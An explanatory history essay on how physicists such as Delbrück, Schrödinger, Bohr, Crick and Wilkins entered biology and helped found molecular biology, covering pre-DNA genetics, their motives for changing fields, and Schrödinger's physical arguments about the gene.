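# Physicists entering biology and the founding of molecular biology

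## What was known about heredity before DNA

Molecular biology explains living things by the structure and behaviour of their large molecules, above all the molecules of heredity. It took shape between the 1930s and the 1960s, when researchers established that genes consist of DNA (deoxyribonucleic acid), worked out its structure, and deciphered the code by which cells use it to build proteins. Several of these researchers had begun as physicists, including Max Delbrück, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins. Other physicists, such as Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger, influenced the new science without leaving physics. The physicists joined geneticists, chemists, physicians and bacteriologists, some of whom had studied heredity for decades and still could not say what a gene was.

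### Genes and chromosomes

In the 1860s the monk Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants and found that a trait such as wrinkled seeds could vanish in one generation and return in a later one. That could not happen if the parents' traits blended like paint. Parents had to pass on separate factors that stayed intact even when they had no visible effect. Three botanists rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900, and by 1909 the factors were called genes. The word did not at first imply a physical object. Wilhelm Johannsen, who coined it, rejected the idea that genes were particles, according to *How we learned what genes are made of* in the magazine Works in Progress.

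Evidence that genes were physical came from chromosomes, threadlike bodies in the nucleus of animal and plant cells. Chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent, and a cell copies them before it divides. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University tied genes to chromosomes by breeding the fruit fly *Drosophila*. The work started with a white-eyed fly in 1910, according to Lewis's *Thomas Hunt Morgan and his legacy* (1998). Flies tended to inherit certain traits together, as they would if the genes for those traits lay on one chromosome. The association was imperfect because paired chromosomes exchange segments when egg and sperm cells form. This exchange, called crossing over, separates distant genes more often than neighbouring ones, so the frequency of separation indicates the distance between them. If genes A and B are separated in 5 per cent of offspring, B and C in 3 per cent,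 and A and C in about 8 per cent, then B lies between A and C. Although no one had seen a gene, geneticists could use many such crosses to arrange genes in a line, and by the 1920s they had maps of fly chromosomes.

Geneticists could also put an upper limit on the size of a gene. In his 1922 paper *Variation Due to Change in the Individual Gene*, Hermann J. Muller, a former student of Morgan's, divided the length of a chromosome by the smallest number of genes it could hold. He took the length as a few thousandths of a millimetre and the number as some hundreds. Each gene would then be at most about a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre long, far too small to see with a light microscope.

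### Mutation

A mutation is a heritable change in a gene. Mutations were rarely found in 1922, and Muller compared studying their frequency to studying how dollar bills are distributed on a sidewalk. He and Edgar Altenburg had nevertheless estimated that at least a thousand years, and probably far more, would pass before half of ordinary fly genes had changed. Muller likened this stability to that of radium atoms.

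A cell normally carries two copies of a gene, one on each chromosome of a pair. When one copy mutated, the other stayed the same, even though it had the same composition and was in the same cell. A chemical influence spreading through the cell should have reached both. Muller concluded that mutations were accidents on the scale of molecules.

Muller then found that he could cause mutations with X-rays. Gleason's *Hermann Joseph Muller's Study of X-rays as a Mutagen, (1926-1927)* describes three experiments in which Muller exposed flies to X-rays, mated them and looked for mutations in the offspring. Geneticists no longer had to wait for mutations to arise spontaneously, and they had a physical cause whose dose they could set and measure.

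### What nobody knew

By about 1935, geneticists knew that genes lie in order along chromosomes, that they are extremely small and stable, and that X-rays can change them. They did not know what a gene consists of, how a cell copies it, or how it produces its effects. Some were unsure whether the gene was a physical object. Morgan said in his June 1934 Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine*, that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were "real or purely fictitious".

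Muller had stated the problem of copying most clearly. A gene somehow turns material around it into another gene of the same kind. Chemists already used the word autocatalysis for a substance promoting its own formation, but Muller was puzzled that a gene altered by accident goes on to reproduce the altered version. Since a gene's particular structure can change while its ability to be copied remains, that ability must come from some general feature of construction that all genes share. Muller called the nature of this feature the most fundamental question of genetics, and added that any material that could copy its own variations would evolve, because the variants would multiply and compete.

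Leonard Troland proposed in 1917 that genes grow as crystals do. Each part attracts similar material from its surroundings, and the pieces lock together into a replica. Muller thought this might be right in outline, but he objected that in a solid, three-dimensional body the parts in the middle would have little chance to mould anything. A gene would have to be built in some special way, and Muller could not say how.

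How genes act was just as obscure. Particular genes determined whether an organism had a certain enzyme, or whether a person excreted homogentisic acid in the urine, the mark of the inherited disease alkaptonuria. Muller pointed out that it would be absurd to infer that the alkaptonuria gene consists of homogentisic acid, and no better to infer from the other cases that a gene is an enzyme. Too many reactions lie between a gene and the trait it affects. Breeding experiments reveal a gene only through such distant effects, so Muller wrote in 1936 that the geneticist was "helpless to analyse these properties further" and asked physicists and chemists to step in (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, 2005).

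### Why proteins seemed the likely material

Chromosomes contain two kinds of large molecule, protein and nucleic acid. A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that suits the protein to a task. Enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions, are proteins, and so are antibodies, which attach to particular foreign substances.

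A nucleic acid is also a chain. Each link carries one of four bases, which in DNA are adenine, guanine, thymine and cytosine. RNA, or ribonucleic acid, has uracil instead of thymine. Chemists had known of nucleic acids since the 1860s, when Friedrich Miescher isolated "nuclein" from cell nuclei and suspected that it had a part in heredity, and Albrecht Kossel identified the bases between 1891 and 1901, according to *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life*.

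Most biologists who considered what genes were made of favoured protein. *100 years of the theory of the gene* notes that Morgan supposed the gene was probably a protein particle. Genes have a vast range of precise effects, so their material had to come in just as many forms, and proteins plainly did. A chain of only ten amino acids, with twenty choices at each place, can take about ten trillion forms.

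Four bases can provide as much variety as amino acids if they can occur in any order. A chain of 22 bases would then have more possible forms than a chain of ten amino acids. But chemists did not believe the order was free. On the evidence they had, the four bases occurred in equal amounts, and the accepted view, the tetranucleotide hypothesis, was that one block of four repeated along the molecule. Four different bases can be arranged in a block in at most 24 orders, and repeating the block adds no more possibilities, however long the chain grows. Such a molecule might serve as scaffolding, but it could hardly specify an organism.

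In the mid-1930s the chemist Wendell Stanley crystallised tobacco mosaic virus, which infects plants, and identified its active component as protein. Many biologists thought viruses were similar to genes, so the result also seemed to support the idea that genes were made of protein. As *A Speculative History of DNA* points out, Stanley was mistaken, though the work earned him a share of a Nobel Prize in 1946. The virus also contains RNA, which carries its genetic information.

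The historian Olby (1990) describes another attraction of the protein theory in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*. If genes and their products are both proteins, a cell does not need to translate one kind of molecule into another. Copying a gene becomes a special case of making protein, and nucleic acid could merely assist in the process. The theory could also accommodate evidence that might have suggested genes were made of nucleic acid. Ultraviolet light at the wavelengths nucleic acid absorbs was known to cause mutations, but two radiation biologists replied that the nucleic acid perhaps only absorbed the energy and passed it to the adjacent protein, which nobody could yet rule out.

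### Phages and Muller's suggestion

Geneticists had learned a great deal from flies, but a fly has many cells, and they could not get at the genes inside them. Bacteria and viruses also reproduce and are far simpler. A bacterium is a single cell with no nucleus, and many kinds divide within half an hour under good conditions. A virus is smaller still and multiplies only inside a living cell. Viruses that infect bacteria are called bacteriophages, or phages. The phages that later became important in genetics are about half protein and half nucleic acid, as Hayes (1993) explains in the memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. About thirty minutes after one particle enters a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new particles.

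In 1922 it was not clear what phages were. Félix d'Herelle had reported in 1917 that something in the stools of dysentery patients passed through a fine filter and dissolved dysentery bacteria. A drop of it destroyed a colony, a drop from that colony destroyed another, and so on. An ordinary poison would have grown weaker with each transfer, so this agent had to be multiplying. D'Herelle thought it was a virus, but many others thought it was an enzyme.

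Muller thought the agent resembled a gene. It reproduced itself, and André Gratia had found that it could change to attack different bacteria and then reproduce in the changed form. Muller considered this property distinctive of genes, and thought it would be "a curious coincidence indeed" if it had arisen twice, by two unrelated mechanisms. If phages were genes, experimenters could filter them, partly isolate them, treat them in test tubes and then look for changes in their effect on bacteria, which they could not do with the genes of a fly. Muller wrote that geneticists might one day "grind genes in a mortar and cook them in a beaker".

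Muller was more cautious about phages than later writers suggest. He wrote that it would be "very rash to call these bodies genes", and raised the possibility that they were in the last pages of a paper mostly about flies and maize. Hayes says Muller proposed phage as the simplest possible model for studying genes, and Haber (2023), in *101 years ago*, credits Muller with predicting that knowledge of the hereditary material would come from bacteria and phages, not from *Drosophila*. For the time being, Muller recommended organisms whose genetic make-up the experimenter could control, which nobody could yet do with phages. According to the blog Genes to Genomes, many biologists still doubted in the early 1940s that even bacteria had genes. But Muller's reasoning was sound, and it led him to hope that geneticists would become bacteriologists, chemists and physicists too.

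### People and dates, 1932 to 1966

| Year | Event | People and their training |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | The lecture "Light and Life" asked whether physics and chemistry can fully account for living things | Niels Bohr (physics) |
| 1935 | A paper from Berlin treated the gene as a molecule and mutation as a change in its state | Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky (biology), Karl Zimmer (physics), Max Delbrück (physics) |
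| 1939 | Experiments in California measured how phages multiply | Emory Ellis (biochemistry), Delbrück |
| 1943 | The fluctuation test showed that bacteria acquire resistance to phage by mutation | Salvador Luria (medicine), Delbrück |
| 1944 | Experiments on pneumonia bacteria identified DNA as the substance that transfers a heritable trait | Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod, Maclyn McCarty (all medicine) |
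| 1944 | *What Is Life?* presented the gene to a wide readership as a problem in physics | Erwin Schrödinger (physics) |
| 1952 | Experiments with labelled phage indicated that DNA, not protein, carries phage heredity | Alfred Hershey (chemistry and bacteriology), Martha Chase (biology) |
| 1953 | A model of DNA as a double helix appeared, along with X-ray evidence | James Watson (biology), Francis Crick (physics), Rosalind Franklin (physical chemistry), Maurice Wilkins (physics) |
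| 1954 | The first published scheme derived proteins from the order of bases in the double helix | George Gamow (physics) |
| 1957 | The lecture "On Protein Synthesis" set out how base order could determine proteins | Crick |
| 1958–59 | X-ray work gave the first three-dimensional structures of proteins | John Kendrew, Max Perutz (both chemistry) |
| 1961 | Work on bacteria explained how some genes switch others on and off | François Jacob (medicine, then biology), Jacques Monod (biology) |
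| 1961 | A test-tube experiment identified the first word of the genetic code | Marshall Nirenberg (zoology and biochemistry), Heinrich Matthaei (botany) |
| 1966 | Biochemists completed the table of the code | Nirenberg, Har Gobind Khorana (chemistry), and others |

Seven of these 24 people were physicists by training. A different choice of events would change the proportion, but hardly enough to give physicists a majority. Three of the seven, Bohr, Schrödinger and Gamow, contributed ideas to biology but no experiments. Olby also finds that most of the founders did not train as physicists.

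Luria earned his degree in medicine, at Turin in 1935, according to the Nobel Foundation's biography *Salvador E. Luria*. He learned physics afterwards, while training in radiology and during a year among the physicists in Rome, as the National Library of Medicine's *Biographical Overview* describes. His is the background that writers most often get wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him another physicist turned biologist, like Delbrück.

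### What "molecular biology" has meant

The name "molecular biology" dates from 1938, when Warren Weaver used it in a report for the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for much of the early research. Weaver applied it broadly to the use of delicate new instruments to study ever finer details of life processes. William Astbury, who took X-ray pictures of wool and other fibres at Leeds, did much to spread the term. He used it for an approach to biology that searched for the molecular plan beneath the forms and functions biologists had traditionally described. In this sense, the subject included the structure of wool protein as much as the gene.

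After 1953 the term "molecular biology" narrowed to mean the study of the relation between nucleic acids and proteins, that is, how a cell stores hereditary information, copies it and uses it to make proteins. Olby notes that this largely left out fats, carbohydrates and the chemistry by which cells obtain energy, all of great interest to biochemists. From the 1970s on, as researchers learned how cells control the use of their genes, the subject spread into the study of embryos, cancer and evolution.

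Molecular biology never had firm borders. Some biochemists considered it part of biochemistry, and scientists and historians still disagree about who founded it. Crick adopted the label because he was tired of telling curious clergymen that his work was a mixture of crystallography, biophysics, biochemistry and genetics.

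## Why physicists turned to biology

When Muller appealed to physicists for help in 1936, Max Delbrück had already been learning biology for about four years. He had trained at Göttingen as a theoretical physicist and hoped that living things would reveal a limit to existing physics, as atoms had a few years earlier. Other physicists came later and for other reasons. The usual explanations for the move are a hope for new principles, money from the Rockefeller Foundation, flight from Nazi Germany and, after 1945, disgust with weapons work. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and much of it concerns only Delbrück.

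### Bohr's complementarity

Delbrück got this hope from Niels Bohr, with whom he had worked in Copenhagen. Complementarity was Bohr's account of what physicists had learned about observation from quantum mechanics. In a 1938 address included in his *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, he called two pieces of information about an atomic object complementary if the experiment that yields one rules out the conditions needed for the other. Nobody can combine the two into a single picture, but both are essential to what physicists can know about the object.

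Delbrück gave an example in the lecture *A Physicist Looks at Biology* (1949). A hydrogen atom in an excited state has a definite energy above its lowest level. Physicists can calculate the probability that the atom will drop to its lowest state and give off light within a given time, but not the moment when it will do so. Someone who wanted a better prediction might try to locate the atom's electron. That requires light of very short wavelength, which exchanges an uncontrollable amount of energy with the atom and may leave it in any of its excited states. The experimenter has then learned the electron's position but no longer knows the atom's energy, and can predict no better than before. In Bohr's view, better instruments would not help, because no possible experiment can determine both the position and the energy at once.

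On 15 August 1932 Bohr gave the opening lecture, "Light and Life", at a congress of light-therapy physicians in Copenhagen, and suggested that biology might be in a similar position to atomic physics. In the published version, *Light and Life* (1933), he cautioned that atoms do not resemble organisms any more than other physical things do. He was comparing what the two sciences could explain. Classical mechanics cannot account for the stability of atoms, so physicists had to accept the quantum of action, the smallest unit of physical action, as a basic fact. Biologists might likewise have to accept life as "an elementary fact" (quoted in *life is like the quantum of action* on the website Science-Education-Research).

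Bohr also argued that a biologist could not find out what every atom in an animal is doing without interfering so drastically that the animal would die. Any experiment on a living animal therefore leaves some uncertainty about its atoms, and Bohr suggested that this might be just enough to prevent biologists from discovering the secret of life. That follows only if the secret lies in the exact state of one individual's atoms. If biologists can learn what they need from the parts of many dead cells, killing the cells does not matter.

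Delbrück came to hear Bohr's lecture "Light and Life". He told Carolyn Harding in a 1978 interview, published as *Max Delbrück* (1979), that he had already heard Bohr apply complementarity to biology, psychology and politics, and had found it fascinating but annoyingly vague. The idea made sense to him only when Bohr compared the cell to the hydrogen atom. A physicist could do classical physics for a lifetime without deriving a hydrogen atom from it, and perhaps a chemist could analyse compound after compound without arriving at a living bacterium. Delbrück valued the lecture because Bohr, usually so cautious, had for once made a prediction definite enough that it could be proved wrong. He turned down a post with the physicist Wolfgang Pauli in Zurich and became assistant to Lise Meitner in Berlin, because there were biologists nearby.

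Few others took it up. By Delbrück's account, most physicists knew too little biology to care, and biochemists such as Otto Meyerhof dismissed it. Bohr did not turn it into a research programme either, as *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics* points out. Nevertheless, a real puzzle made chemistry look inadequate. Proteins control the manufacture of other molecules in the cell. If making a protein requires other proteins to join each amino acid to the next, the cell must first make those proteins, which need still others, and so on without end.

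Delbrück himself wavered on complementarity. Stanley's crystals of tobacco mosaic virus had impressed him, and in August 1937, shortly before leaving Germany, he wrote a memorandum on the "riddle of life". He reasoned that virus particles must be molecules because they behaved so uniformly. He assumed that the host only nourished and protected them, so that a virus copied itself much as a gene does. On this view, replication was "a particular trick of organic chemistry" and not complementary to atomic physics.

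### Delbrück's 1949 essay

Twelve years later, after long experience with phages, Delbrück returned to complementarity. *A Physicist Looks at Biology* begins by contrasting the two sciences. Matter behaves the same way on Earth as on the most distant stars, and the great successes of physics have brought separate subjects under one theory, as when Newton explained the motion of both planets and falling bodies. But an organism is a product of history, and every cell carries the results of a billion years of trials by its ancestors, so a physicist has less reason to expect universal laws in biology.

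One candidate for such a law was Weber's law, which states that the smallest change in a stimulus that makes a cell respond is proportional to the strength of the stimulus. If a cell in light of 100 units responds when the light increases by 5, at 1,000 units it needs an increase of 50. The proportion holds only over a middle range, but a physicist would not reject the law for that reason alone. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and density of a gas, also fails at high densities, yet it was one of the main clues to the theory that gases consist of moving molecules.

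Delbrück worried that natural selection can produce what looks like a law. A proportional response is useful to an organism that must cope with both dim and bright light, so selection could have produced one by combining several unrelated mechanisms. He compared selection to an assistant so anxious to please a professor that he discards all the data that conflict with the professor's theory. Almost thirty years later he still thought this ambiguity affected all of biology, and he gave Harding the example of human sight, which works over a wide range of brightness partly because the pupil opens and closes.

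Reproduction looked more fundamental, since it occurs throughout the living world and nowhere else. But nobody could separate it from the whole cell, and no one had observed a gene reproducing outside an intact one. Phages, which had seemed to offer a simpler case, also depend on a whole cell, and that cell must be actively taking up nutrients, contrary to what Delbrück had supposed in 1937. One phage also becomes several hundred, which is more complicated than one cell becoming two, and when two different phages infect the same bacterium, many of the offspring combine features of both.

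The biologist August Doermann had tried to observe the process earlier by breaking infected bacteria open before they burst. For about the first half of the infection, he found no active phages. The first complete phages to appear already included as high a proportion of recombinants as the final crop. Copying and recombination had apparently taken place before any active phages could be detected.

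Delbrück then recalled that physicists at the start of the twentieth century had hoped to work out the atom's structure from the frequencies of the light it emits, which they took for vibrations like those of a solid object. This programme was reasonable and turned up many regularities. But once physicists knew that an atom consists of a nucleus and electrons, they could show by simple arguments that no classical system made of those parts could behave as atoms do. In 1913 Bohr dealt with this paradox by making assumptions that disgusted many physicists. Delbrück suspected that biochemists were still at the earlier stage, with a sensible programme and a paradox they had yet to discover.

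Delbrück also argued that physicists could not simply treat the cell as an enormous molecule and calculate its behaviour. Chemists determine the structure of a molecule by examining a practically infinite number of identical copies. He thought that much in a cell depends on fine details of structure, down to single atoms. Observing these details would require a practically infinite number of cells in identical quantum states, which he thought was probably impossible even in principle. Some features of the cell, "including perhaps even replication", might therefore be incompatible with a strict application of quantum mechanics. He advised biologists to study cells on their own terms and to form theories "without fear of contradicting molecular physics".

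The weakest step in this argument is the inference from cells to replication. No two cells match atom for atom, but that does not mean copying depends on the differences. If a cell keeps its hereditary information in one kind of molecule, and chemists can collect many identical copies of it, they can study it like any other molecule.

Delbrück admitted that biology had not yet produced a clear paradox. He sympathised with readers who feared that such speculation would encourage defeatism or vitalism, the belief that life depends on something beyond physics and chemistry. He defended the speculation on the grounds that Bohr's suggestion had been the "prime motive" for at least one physicist's interest in biology, and might be so for others.

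### Whether the paradox appeared

Delbrück's biographers often say he was looking for new laws of physics. The philosopher Daniel McKaughan disputed this in 2005, and argued that this idea owes more than most writers admit to Schrödinger, who speculated in *What Is Life?* about "other laws of physics" in living matter. In McKaughan's account, Bohr held that describing an organism in terms of purposes and describing it as a mechanism exclude each other, but that a full understanding of life requires both. Delbrück was less of a philosopher than Bohr, and hoped experiments would show that at least some aspects of life cannot be reduced to physics and chemistry.

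The 1949 essay fits McKaughan's reading better than the usual one. Delbrück expected laws that would involve new concepts and be "only loosely related to those of physics". He did not propose to correct the equations of quantum mechanics. But the two readings are closer than they look, because he did expect to find where existing physics stops applying, which physicists would have considered a major discovery. In 1954 he wrote to Bohr that his "secret" motive had always been to find a biological system that would lead to a paradox like the one classical physicists found in the atom. Balorda (2023), in *Reductionism Debate in Molecular Biology*, cites this letter and concludes that Delbrück opposed reducing biology to physics. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen disagrees, partly because Bohr and other theoretical physicists of the time thought chemistry had little independence from physics. But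 a physicist can believe that and still expect biology to be different, as Delbrück evidently did.

By the time Delbrück wrote to Bohr, ordinary chemistry had proved enough to explain how genes are copied, the process that had seemed most likely to reveal a paradox. In the double helix of 1953, the order of bases on one strand of DNA determines the order on the other, so each strand can serve as a pattern for a new partner. The Max Delbrück Center's *How Max Delbrück made the “quantum leap” from light to molecular biology* quotes him as saying that the discovery "solved all the mysteries in terms of classical models".

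In his Nobel lecture, *A Physicist's Renewed Look at Biology* (1969), Delbrück reached the same conclusion: "This riddle of life has been solved." He added that the outcome had not been obvious. In the mid-1930s genes were abstract units that geneticists used to calculate the results of crosses, and they might have proved impossible to analyse chemically, as Bohr had suggested.

Delbrück held on to the idea of complementarity, and after 1953 he looked for it in how a fungus responds to light. His Nobel lecture treats the mind as something that molecular genetics, for all its success, had not explained. He argued that any theory of how the brain reasons presupposes a notion of truth, so truth cannot be merely something that brains evolved. *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball* reports that he eventually accepted that all dynamic systems in biology follow the laws of physics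 and chemistry. Yet in 1978 he told Harding that psychology and molecular biology were certainly complementary, although nobody could yet formulate the relation very well.

A milder form of the idea has lasted better. According to The Scientist, chemists need a pure sample to determine a molecule's structure, while biologists need the mixed contents of a living cell to see what the molecule does. This is a practical inconvenience, since researchers can do the two experiments on different samples and combine the results.

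### Money from the Rockefeller Foundation

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, joined the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 and ran its programme in experimental biology from 1933 to 1951. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes its central idea as applying the well-developed tools of physics and chemistry to unanswered questions about life. Weaver later explained that this was difficult because of the complexity of living things. Physicists had dealt successfully with problems of a few variables, and with problems of billions of variables that they could treat statistically. Biologists faced a middling number of variables that they could not separate, since they could not take out a living animal's heart and study it alone, as a watchmaker can with a spring.

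Weaver's staff looked for researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems. The Foundation gave large grants to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala. It also supported Linus Pauling's work on chemical bonds, George Beadle and Edward Tatum's research on how genes control metabolism, and studies of embryos, vitamins and photosynthesis. The historian Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), put the Foundation's spending on molecular biology in the United States at about $25 million between 1932 and 1959.

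Historians disagree about how much this money shaped the science. Kay thought it had a large influence, and linked Weaver's choices to the Foundation's wish for a "science of man" that would help manage human behaviour. Pnina Abir-Am had argued in 1982 that the Foundation deserved less credit, because it did more to move instruments from physics into biology than to encourage new ideas. Delbrück's view gives Abir-Am's argument some support. He told Harding that physicists had contributed immensely to biology's techniques but not so much to its concepts, and that those who arrived with a technique and went looking for a problem had mostly failed.

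In Weaver's favour, 15 of the 18 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 had received Rockefeller money, on average more than nineteen years before the prize, so the Foundation was clearly not just rewarding people already famous for the work. But it supported so many of the leading laboratories that it was likely to have supported most of the winners, and we cannot tell from the figure what they would have done without the money.

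The programme is a weaker explanation of why physicists changed fields. Pauling was a chemist, Beadle a geneticist and Tatum a biochemist. Delbrück did benefit, but he was interested in biology before the Foundation paid him to study it. A visitor from its Paris office, checking on former fellows, found him in Berlin reading a book by the geneticist R. A. Fisher and suggested a fellowship in London. Delbrück said he would rather go to Caltech, where Morgan's group now worked, and the visitor agreed at once.

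### Exile from Nazi Germany

Delbrück also had political reasons to accept. Hitler came to power a few months after Delbrück moved to Berlin, and Jewish colleagues soon began to lose their posts or their right to attend seminars. Delbrück was not Jewish, but he and five or six other theoretical physicists, whom he called internal exiles, began meeting privately, mostly at his mother's house. At his suggestion they invited biologists and biochemists, including Timoféeff-Ressovsky, and the 1935 paper on the gene as a molecule grew out of this contact. Meitner employed Delbrück to advise her on physics, so he thought of his work in biology as "black market research".

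Delbrück needed political approval as well as academic qualifications to lecture at a German university. To get it, he had to attend a camp where party members lectured on the new state and the candidates held supposedly free discussions. After three weeks at one near Kiel, he was told that he was not yet politically mature enough. He tried again at a second camp, in Thuringia, and evidently spoke too openly there too. The Foundation required a guarantee that he could return to his job in Berlin, and he had one when he left for Caltech in 1937. The outbreak of war prevented his return, according to the introduction to his *How It Was*.

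Delbrück was already interested in biology before the Nazis took power, and had chosen Berlin for its biologists. The Nazis closed off a university career for him in Germany and helped send him to a country where he could make biology his main work. Most physicists who fled Germany kept doing physics, and several helped build the atomic bomb, so exile alone does not explain why a physicist would change subject.

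### War work and the bomb

Many more physicists took up biology after 1945, and a common explanation is that they wanted nothing more to do with weapons. *Biophysics* describes many of Schrödinger's first readers as tired of war work and wanting a new outlet for their talents. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* notes that some of the newcomers had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. But these physicists may have changed fields because they were tired or their wartime jobs had ended, without feeling any revulsion at their old work.

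Maurice Wilkins provides the best evidence that revulsion at the bomb was a motive. He had worked at Berkeley on separating uranium isotopes for it, and said in his 1962 Nobel lecture, "Partly on account of the bomb, I had lost some interest in physics." He gave other reasons in the same passage: Schrödinger's book had impressed him, research on the molecules that control life seemed more ambitious than solid-state physics, and senior physicists encouraged the move. In old age he spoke more strongly, saying that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had disgusted him.

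Leo Szilard was drawn to biology years before he worked on the atomic bomb, although his career could suggest that the bomb turned him towards it. He helped to start the American bomb project, campaigned in 1945 against using the bomb on Japanese cities, and took up biology soon after the war. But in his reminiscences he recalled being strongly tempted by biology in London in 1933, when he had just left Germany. The physiologist A. V. Hill offered to find him a job teaching physiology, and told him he could read up each lesson the day before. Then Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and nuclear physics occupied him for more than a decade.

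Francis Crick spent the war designing naval mines rather than working on the bomb. In his memoir *What Mad Pursuit* (1988), he described choosing a new subject by what he called the gossip test, the idea that people are really interested in whatever they gossip about. He noticed that he kept talking about the brain and the border between the living and the non-living. Both seemed mysterious to many people, and Crick wanted to show that physics and chemistry could explain them, whereas Delbrück had gone into biology hoping that they could not.

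Historians of postwar biophysics pay as much attention to opportunity as to conscience. Nicolas Rasmussen, in *The Mid-Century Biophysics Bubble* (1997), connects the subject's rapid growth in America with public hopes that the science behind the bomb could also serve life and medicine. Evelyn Fox Keller, whose 1990 work Balorda cites, emphasises that physicists brought social authority to biology as well as skills. The war had greatly increased that authority. In Britain, John Randall had helped to invent the cavity magnetron, which made compact and powerful radar possible. After the war he obtained public money for a biophysics unit at King's College London, and took Wilkins with him.

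## Schrödinger's "What Is Life?" and its influence

Many of the physicists who took up biology after the war had read *What Is Life?*, a short book by Erwin Schrödinger. Schrödinger was a founder of quantum mechanics and had never worked in biology. He took his physics of the gene from the paper that Timoféeff-Ressovsky, Zimmer and Delbrück had published in Berlin in 1935.

### The 1935 paper and the size of a gene

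Timoféeff-Ressovsky reported how often X-rays and gamma rays caused mutations in flies, Zimmer worked out what the numbers implied about genes, and Delbrück proposed a physical model. Delbrück described the gene as "a well-defined assemblage of atoms" (quoted in *Genesis of What Is Life?*). The three concluded that a mutation is a rearrangement of atoms within one molecule (History of Information, *Timofeeff-Ressovsky Publishes One of the Key Conceptual Papers*), which they assumed was a protein (Why Evolution Is True, *Happy birthday Max Delbruck*, 2016).

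Zimmer contributed target theory, a way to infer the size of an unseen target from how often random shots hit it. Schrödinger explained the reasoning in *What Is Life?* (1944). Mutations increase in exact proportion to the dose of radiation, so a single event must be enough to cause one. If a gene needed two separate hits to mutate, doubling the dose would roughly quadruple the mutations. The wavelength of the rays makes no difference if experimenters measure the dose by the number of ionisations, events in which radiation knocks electrons out of atoms. The single event is therefore probably an ionisation, and it must happen close enough to the gene to disturb it.

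If a dose causes *n* ionisations per cubic centimetre and a small fraction *p* of the germ cells mutate in a particular way, the volume of the target is *p*/*n*. In Schrödinger's example, which used invented numbers, 50,000 ionisations per cubic centimetre make one cell in 1,000 mutate, so the target is one fifty-millionth of a cubic centimetre. Delbrück used the real data and obtained a cube about ten atoms wide, containing about 1,000 atoms. Earlier estimates, based on the length of fly chromosomes, had put the upper limit for a gene at a few million atoms.

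Delbrück's figure was much too small. A gene for a protein of 300 amino acids has 900 base pairs, which contain more than 50,000 atoms. Target theory measures the volume in which an ionisation produces one particular mutation. That equals the volume of the gene only if every ionisation inside the gene causes that mutation and no ionisation outside does. Many hits cause some other change, or none that lasts, because cells repair much of the damage to their DNA, and this makes the gene look too small. Radiation also splits nearby water molecules into reactive fragments that drift to the DNA and damage it, which makes the gene look too large. The two errors need not cancel. At one point Schrödinger stated the result cautiously, as a fair chance of mutation when an ionisation occurs within about ten atoms of a particular spot, but he went on to treat 1,000 atoms as the approximate size of a gene.

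Few people read the 1935 paper. The journal closed after three issues, and Delbrück joked that the paper had received "a funeral first class" (Nicholson 2025, *What Is Life? Revisited*). Luria, one of those few readers, came across it in Rome some years before Schrödinger's book appeared, according to Genes to Genomes. Schrödinger learned of it in 1942 from the physicist Paul Ewald.

### Why genes ought to be unreliable

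Schrödinger resigned his chair in Berlin in 1933 in protest against the Nazis and eventually settled in Dublin. In February 1943 he gave the public lectures that became *What Is Life?* to about 400 people at Trinity College. So many others were turned away that he repeated each lecture the following Monday.

Schrödinger began with a problem from statistical physics. Heat keeps atoms in constant, random motion, so small groups of them behave unpredictably. A bank of fog sinks at a steady speed, but under a microscope each droplet moves erratically as air molecules strike it. The steady speed is an average over a great many droplets. The typical deviation from a law concerning *n* molecules is about √*n*. For 100 molecules that is 10, or 10 per cent. For a million it is 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. A physicist would therefore expect any part of an organism that works reliably to contain an enormous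 number of atoms.

Genes do not fit this expectation. By the same rule, a collection of 1,000 atoms would depart from the average by about 3 per cent. Yet the Habsburgs, who ruled Austria and for a time Spain, passed on a protruding lower lip from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth. In all that time, the random motion of heat at body temperature had not disturbed the gene responsible.

### The molecule as the answer

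Schrödinger took his answer from Delbrück. The atoms of a gene form a molecule, and chemical bonds hold them in place. Quantum mechanics explains why a molecule does not drift gradually from one arrangement to another. It can have only certain energies, and it must acquire enough energy to cross a barrier before it can change from one stable arrangement to another. Propyl alcohol, for instance, has two forms made of the same atoms, with the oxygen attached in different places. Neither turns into the other by itself, because the oxygen would first have to come loose. If a mutation is a rearrangement of this kind, that would explain why mutations occur in jumps, with no intermediate forms.

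The average time before a molecule crosses the barrier is

*t* = τ exp(*W*/*kT*)

where *W* is the height of the barrier, *T* is the absolute temperature, and *k* is a constant that converts temperature into energy, so that *kT* is the typical energy of heat motion. The factor τ is about the time of one atomic vibration, 10⁻¹³ or 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. At each vibration the molecule has another chance to gather the energy *W* by accident, and the exponential expresses how rarely it succeeds. Schrödinger took these examples from Delbrück:

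| Barrier as a multiple of heat energy, *W*/*kT* | Barrier in electron-volts | Average time before a change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | a tenth of a second |
| 50 | 1.5 | 16 months |
| 60 | 1.8 | 30,000 years |

Raising the barrier from 30 to 50 times the thermal energy multiplies the time by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Raising it from 50 to 60 multiplies the time by another e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Doubling the barrier from 30 to 60 therefore turns a tenth of a second into 30,000 years. Schrödinger's electron-volt values are slightly high (at 300 kelvin they should be nearer 0.8, 1.3 and 1.6), but this does not affect the argument. Barriers of this size are common in chemistry, so a gene needs no special force to last for centuries.

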